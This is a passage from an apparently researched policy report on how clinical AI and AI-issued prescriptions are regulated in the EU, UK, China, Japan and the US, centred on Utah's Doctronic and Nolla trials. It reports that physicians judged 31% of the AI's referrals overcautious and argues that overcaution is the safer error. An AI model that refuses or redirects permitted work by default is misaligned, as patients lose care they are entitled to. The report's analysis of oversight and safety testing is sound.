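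The European Commission may also reduce the maker's duties under the AI Act before they take effect. The Omnibus requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply as well. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 on this basis. These include Article 14, on human oversight by design, but not Article 26, so a maker might follow device law on oversight while the hospital's duties under the AI Act stayed the same.

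Device companies wanted to go further and have AI rules for their products set mainly through device law. The Omnibus made such a change for machinery but not for medical devices. In *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the law firm Gleiss Lutz infers from this that the Commission's December 2025 proposal to take devices largely out of the AI Act will not go ahead. Taylor Wessing expects the argument to continue in the separate revision of device law. Taylor Wessing's view seems safer, because the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal for that revision, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

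The Commission also wants to change Rule 11 so that software with little effect on patients is not put in a high risk class, according to a RAPS report on a talk about the proposal. Any software moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body, and so might no longer be high-risk under the AI Act. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for software whose errors a doctor is unlikely to notice.

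### Rules in the UK, China and Japan

Other countries also treat whether software is a device and who decides on treatment as separate questions. Some are more explicit about who decides than the FDA's guidance or the AI Act.

| Country | Advisory software and device law | Explicit rule on automated or AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Usually a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's case | Limits on significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
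| China | Stricter class for software that helps to decide treatment | AI may not automatically generate prescriptions in online care |
| Japan | A device unless a malfunction would pose almost no risk to health | The doctor makes the final decision and is responsible for it |

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The regulator, the MHRA, says in its guidance on medical software that decision support is usually a device when it applies automated reasoning, even a simple dose calculation. Software may fall outside the rules if it only provides information and clinicians rely on their own knowledge. This exception resembles the fourth US criterion, but lacks the FDA's detailed examples about urgency.

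The UK regulates automated decisions through data protection law, in a part of the UK GDPR that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote. A significant decision based on health data requires "meaningful human involvement" unless the patient explicitly consents or certain legal conditions are met. A treatment decision would often be significant, so the law comes closer than Article 14 to requiring a human decision. Superficial review, such as a doctor signing a draft in ten seconds, may not count as meaningful involvement.

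China's device regulator issued rules in 2021 for classifying medical AI software. When an algorithm is not yet well established in medicine, software that uses it to help with decisions, such as guiding medication or planning treatment, is class III, the highest class. Software that uses it only to process data or take measurements is class II. The US makes a similar distinction between information and recommendations, but China treats both kinds of software as devices.

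A separate Chinese rule deals with treatment directly. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for supervising online care require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor in a consultation. Because these rules apply to care over the internet, they would not directly cover an AI that drafts orders for ward patients inside a closed network, although China's general prescribing rules would. Clinical rules rarely depend on a network connection, and these do so because of the patient's location rather than the server's.

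Japan's rule is the most relevant to Hokkaido. In a December 2018 notice, the health ministry stated that a doctor who uses an AI program to support diagnosis or treatment is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final decision. The notice treats the program as a tool that presents information during the doctor's work. If Hokkaido's model summarised a referral letter and left out an allergy, the doctor who prescribed the antibiotic would still be responsible for the decision. The notice does not specify how carefully she must check the summary or how much time the hospital must give her to do it.

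## Prescribing law and the first trials of AI-issued prescriptions

Japan's rule assumes that a doctor makes the final decision about treatment, and American law mostly does too. But since January 2026, Utah has allowed companies to test AI that prescribes drugs, with doctors checking less as each trial goes on. The tests involve cloud services for people at home, not isolated hospital systems, but they matter to hospitals because they move in stages from case-by-case to standing authorisation.

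### Who may order treatment

In the United States, each state decides who may practise medicine. A doctor needs a licence from the state's medical board, which can discipline her or take the licence away. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some pharmacists may also prescribe, within limits that vary by state. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner with a state licence to administer it has prescribed it.

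Software has no medical licence, so a company whose AI prescribes by itself could be accused of practising medicine without one. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore treats this as the chief legal concern about Utah's first trial.

A hospital avoids this problem if its software only drafts orders and a licensed doctor signs each one. Medicare's rules also allow hospitals to use standing orders that medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved and regularly review. Under such an order, a nurse may give a standard dose of potassium when a blood result falls in a set range, and a practitioner must sign the order promptly afterwards. But these rules assume that a trained professional carries out the protocol, so it is legally uncertain whether a hospital could let an AI agent do it, even with the same dose and limits.

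### State laws and H.R. 238

Several US states have recently written the clinician's role into law. A Texas Act of 2025 allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence, review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The Act also requires health records to stay on servers in the United States. Illinois went further for mental health in 2025, barring therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requiring them to approve any treatment plan it produces. Nevada bans companies from offering AI that provides mental health care itself.

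California since 2025, and Arizona since mid-2026, have required a clinician to make any insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software may still approve care by itself. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal usually harms the patient more than a wrong approval. The same rule would be dangerous for prescriptions, where a wrong approval can cause a fatal bleed.

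Some states also allow exceptions through regulatory sandboxes. A Texas law in force since January 2026 created one that allows trials of up to three years. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, also lists sandboxes in Arizona and Delaware, and describes authority over clinical AI in these programmes as unsettled.

No state can waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah's trials therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency could change its position without any change in the law.

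A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), would remove that uncertainty. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe, provided that the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Requiring both permissions would make the bill stricter than Utah's present arrangement in one respect. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

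### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to suspend certain rules for supervised trials. Doctronic, a New York company, signed an agreement with the office and the state's licensing division in October 2025 and launched its service in January 2026. The office's signed text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets a 12-month term and allows one extension of up to a year.

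A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity online and photographs the label on her medicine. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. Its AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends her pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI. The AI may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose, and it must refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

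The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin C and antihistamines to antidepressants, non-insulin diabetes treatments and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which discusses possible changes to the trial, adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the inclusion of spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Doctors usually check potassium and kidney function in patients who take it.

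Doctors check the AI's work in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients across all drugs. In the second phase, doctors must review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. In April 2026 the state described this phase as review soon after the AI issues the prescription. Two published accounts differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases. Dinsmore describes approval of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a 10% sample. A 10% sample would have covered about 100 of the 1,000 patients.

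The state granted only a limited waiver. Its licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement. It also promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescribers on renewals they relied on the AI to make. A prescription in phase three may therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case.

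Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about. It must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". This requirement is weak because a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that has no contact with the company. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If the office stopped the trial, the company would immediately lose its protection from the licensing rules.

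### The first five months

Before the trial, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Diagnosing a new illness differs from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug, so the renewals needed their own test.

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

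| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Approximate share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66% |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 4% |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 2% |
| Refer to a doctor | Physician agreed | 19% |
| Refer to a doctor | Physician thought it overcautious | 9% |

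The method behind the 97% figure favours the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so this review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. Physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had missed a new kidney problem, they would probably have missed it too.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who have an interest in the product, and automation bias could make any reviewer too ready to agree. The state has begun an independent review. Neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The service was still in phase one after seven months, which suggests that it had treated fewer than about 250 patients, unless the state had extended the phase. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals,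 the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 84% and 95%.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* to report no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefit. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

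Overcaution is the safer error here, and the state has said it is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results will no longer describe the system patients use, and it would be sensible to treat the change as a new version, as hospitals do.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

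Dispensing records show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether a hospital later told the patient to stop taking it. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, or offer a free video visit with a doctor, before renewing a prescription. It instead recommended only that the company encourage patients to choose either option and record why any patient refused.

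The office argued that a strict rule would add little safety, because the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full health record matters most. It expected the value of the trial's data to outweigh the remaining risks. A strict rule could also exclude some of the people who would benefit most, it said, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission.

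This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office acknowledged that recent tests and examinations matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her in person. An article in Drug Topics (2026) similarly points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot.

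The memorandum also proposed new limits for the riskier drugs. Flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm but can also disturb it, would come off the list. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, sudden neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned operations, and would refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients on apixaban would also need current laboratory results and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days. These protections are much better than a general instruction to be careful, because each specifies a danger and the required response.

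### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's trial, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI start an acne treatment instead of renewing one. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and upload photographs of their faces. The AI rates their acne and chooses a treatment applied to the skin. Patients who have severe acne or need tablets go to a human clinician. Nolla checks on patients every week and refers those who are not improving.

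Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after issue up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. But Nolla's chief medical adviser told the broadcaster KSL that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

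Nolla's AI has wider authority than one that can only renew prescriptions, but it can probably do less harm. Starting a drug usually takes more judgement than continuing one, because nobody knows yet how the patient will react. However, a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, whereas an unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using it.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had four such trials and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

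### What 100 or 250 patients can show

Suppose doctors find no harmful error in the first *n* patients. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can fail to appear by luck. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the upper limit at 95% confidence:

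(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Patients without a harmful error | Upper limit of the error rate | Stage of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of approval in advance at Nolla |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of phase one at Doctronic |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of full review at Nolla |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of phase two at Doctronic |

A perfect record in 100 patients is therefore compatible with harm to one patient in 33. That rate may be acceptable if the harm is a rash. In the earlier invented example weighing approval against delay, approval stopped being worthwhile once the error rate fell below 2.3%, or below 0.23% if each error did ten times as much harm. A perfect record in Doctronic's 250 patients could show that the error rate is below the first threshold, but even 1,250 patients would not quite be enough for the second.

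The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the company does not change the software. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful errors, the upper limits double, and 250 cases with no noticed error are consistent with an error rate of up to 2.4%.

An average error rate across 192 drugs hides the rate for the most dangerous ones. Only five are listed as blood thinners or drugs that stop platelets clumping. If requests were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the first 250 patients would take one of these five. Even if all seven cases were free of errors, the true error rate for these drugs could be as high as 35%. The version Dinsmore described, with 250 approvals for each class, would have given far better evidence about them. Utah could still require it for the classes where mistakes are hardest to undo.

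Sampling in phase three would find rare errors slowly. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 100 at random, an error that occurs once in 500 renewals would have only an 18% chance of appearing in that month's sample. Doctors would learn more from the same 100 reviews if they mainly chose patients who take risky drugs or were recently in hospital.

### The licensing board's objection

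On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking for Doctronic's trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without one, it warned, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

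The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They added that the board's role was advisory, and that the agencies could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the results and comment on future proposals.

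The reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well, since a doctor was approving each renewal at the time. It did not answer the board's deeper objection, which applies to the later phases. But the board described an ideal refill process that clinics often don't follow. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than a busy clinic, though it cannot examine anyone.

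The board was right about consultation. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped plan the Nolla trial.

### What medical bodies want

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June with its Utah chapter. They expressed concern about the trial and urged the board to press for strong safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

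The American Medical Association's policy on clinical AI calls for a qualified person to intervene at defined points, and earlier when the possible harm is greater. A trial of acne creams fits this policy better than one that handles vitamins and blood thinners the same way. The association also wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance.

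The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, adopted its guidance in April 2024. Under the guidance, physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to justify following or rejecting its advice. Doctronic's proposal cites the guidance as a call for regulators and innovators to work together. But the guidance's main principle is difficult to apply in phase three, because it depends on a physician having chosen to use the AI's advice in a particular case, and most cases will have no such physician.

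Some critics would rather license the software. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for common standards that an AI must meet before it practises medicine. A licence could specify the drugs and patients for which an AI had passed its tests, and a regulator could withdraw the licence. A licence alone would not settle who compensates an injured patient, because software cannot pay damages.

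### Who is liable when no clinician approved the case

Suppose in phase three Doctronic's AI renews apixaban for a woman who has had black stools for a week, a sign of internal bleeding. It does not ask about them, and she has a severe bleed. Under ordinary malpractice law, she would sue the doctor who renewed the drug and try to show that a competent doctor would have asked, but in this case no doctor considered her renewal.

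Her clearest claim is against the company. She could argue that the company was negligent in letting the AI renew a blood thinner without asking about bleeding, or that the AI was a defective product. American courts have not settled how far product liability law covers software, and they would also have to decide whether to compare the AI with a competent doctor or with other software. The office's proposal to require a question about bleeding could help her, because it shows that the danger was foreseeable.

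An injured patient might also sue the clinician named on the prescription. Utah's waiver protects that clinician from discipline by the licensing division, but the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. A court could find that the clinician owed the patient a duty because she let the company use her name, or that she owed none because she took no part in the decision. A clinician would be unwise to agree to this without the company's written promise to cover such claims. The pharmacist could also face a claim if he dispensed the drug despite an obvious interaction in the record.

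The state has tried to keep itself out of such cases by requiring Doctronic to protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims that arise from the company's work under the agreement.

Doctronic's terms of service could have made the patient's claim much harder. The office found one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewal claims from the cap, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from the start from excluding or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs,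 and the state must see the company's terms before launch.

That is an important improvement, but a right to sue is of little use if the company cannot pay. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found the Doctronic contract unclear on the company's accountability for injuries. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she also warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Utah could reduce both risks by requiring proof of insurance before each new phase and another review before each new class of drug.

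A hospital that gave standing authorisation to its own AI agent would have fewer parties to share liability with. Its committee would have approved the limits, its staff would have installed the model, and its servers would hold the logs. If it had built the agent from an open-weight model, the model's licence would probably exclude the developer's liability. An injured patient could then make a fairly simple case that the hospital chose to let software treat her without asking a doctor.
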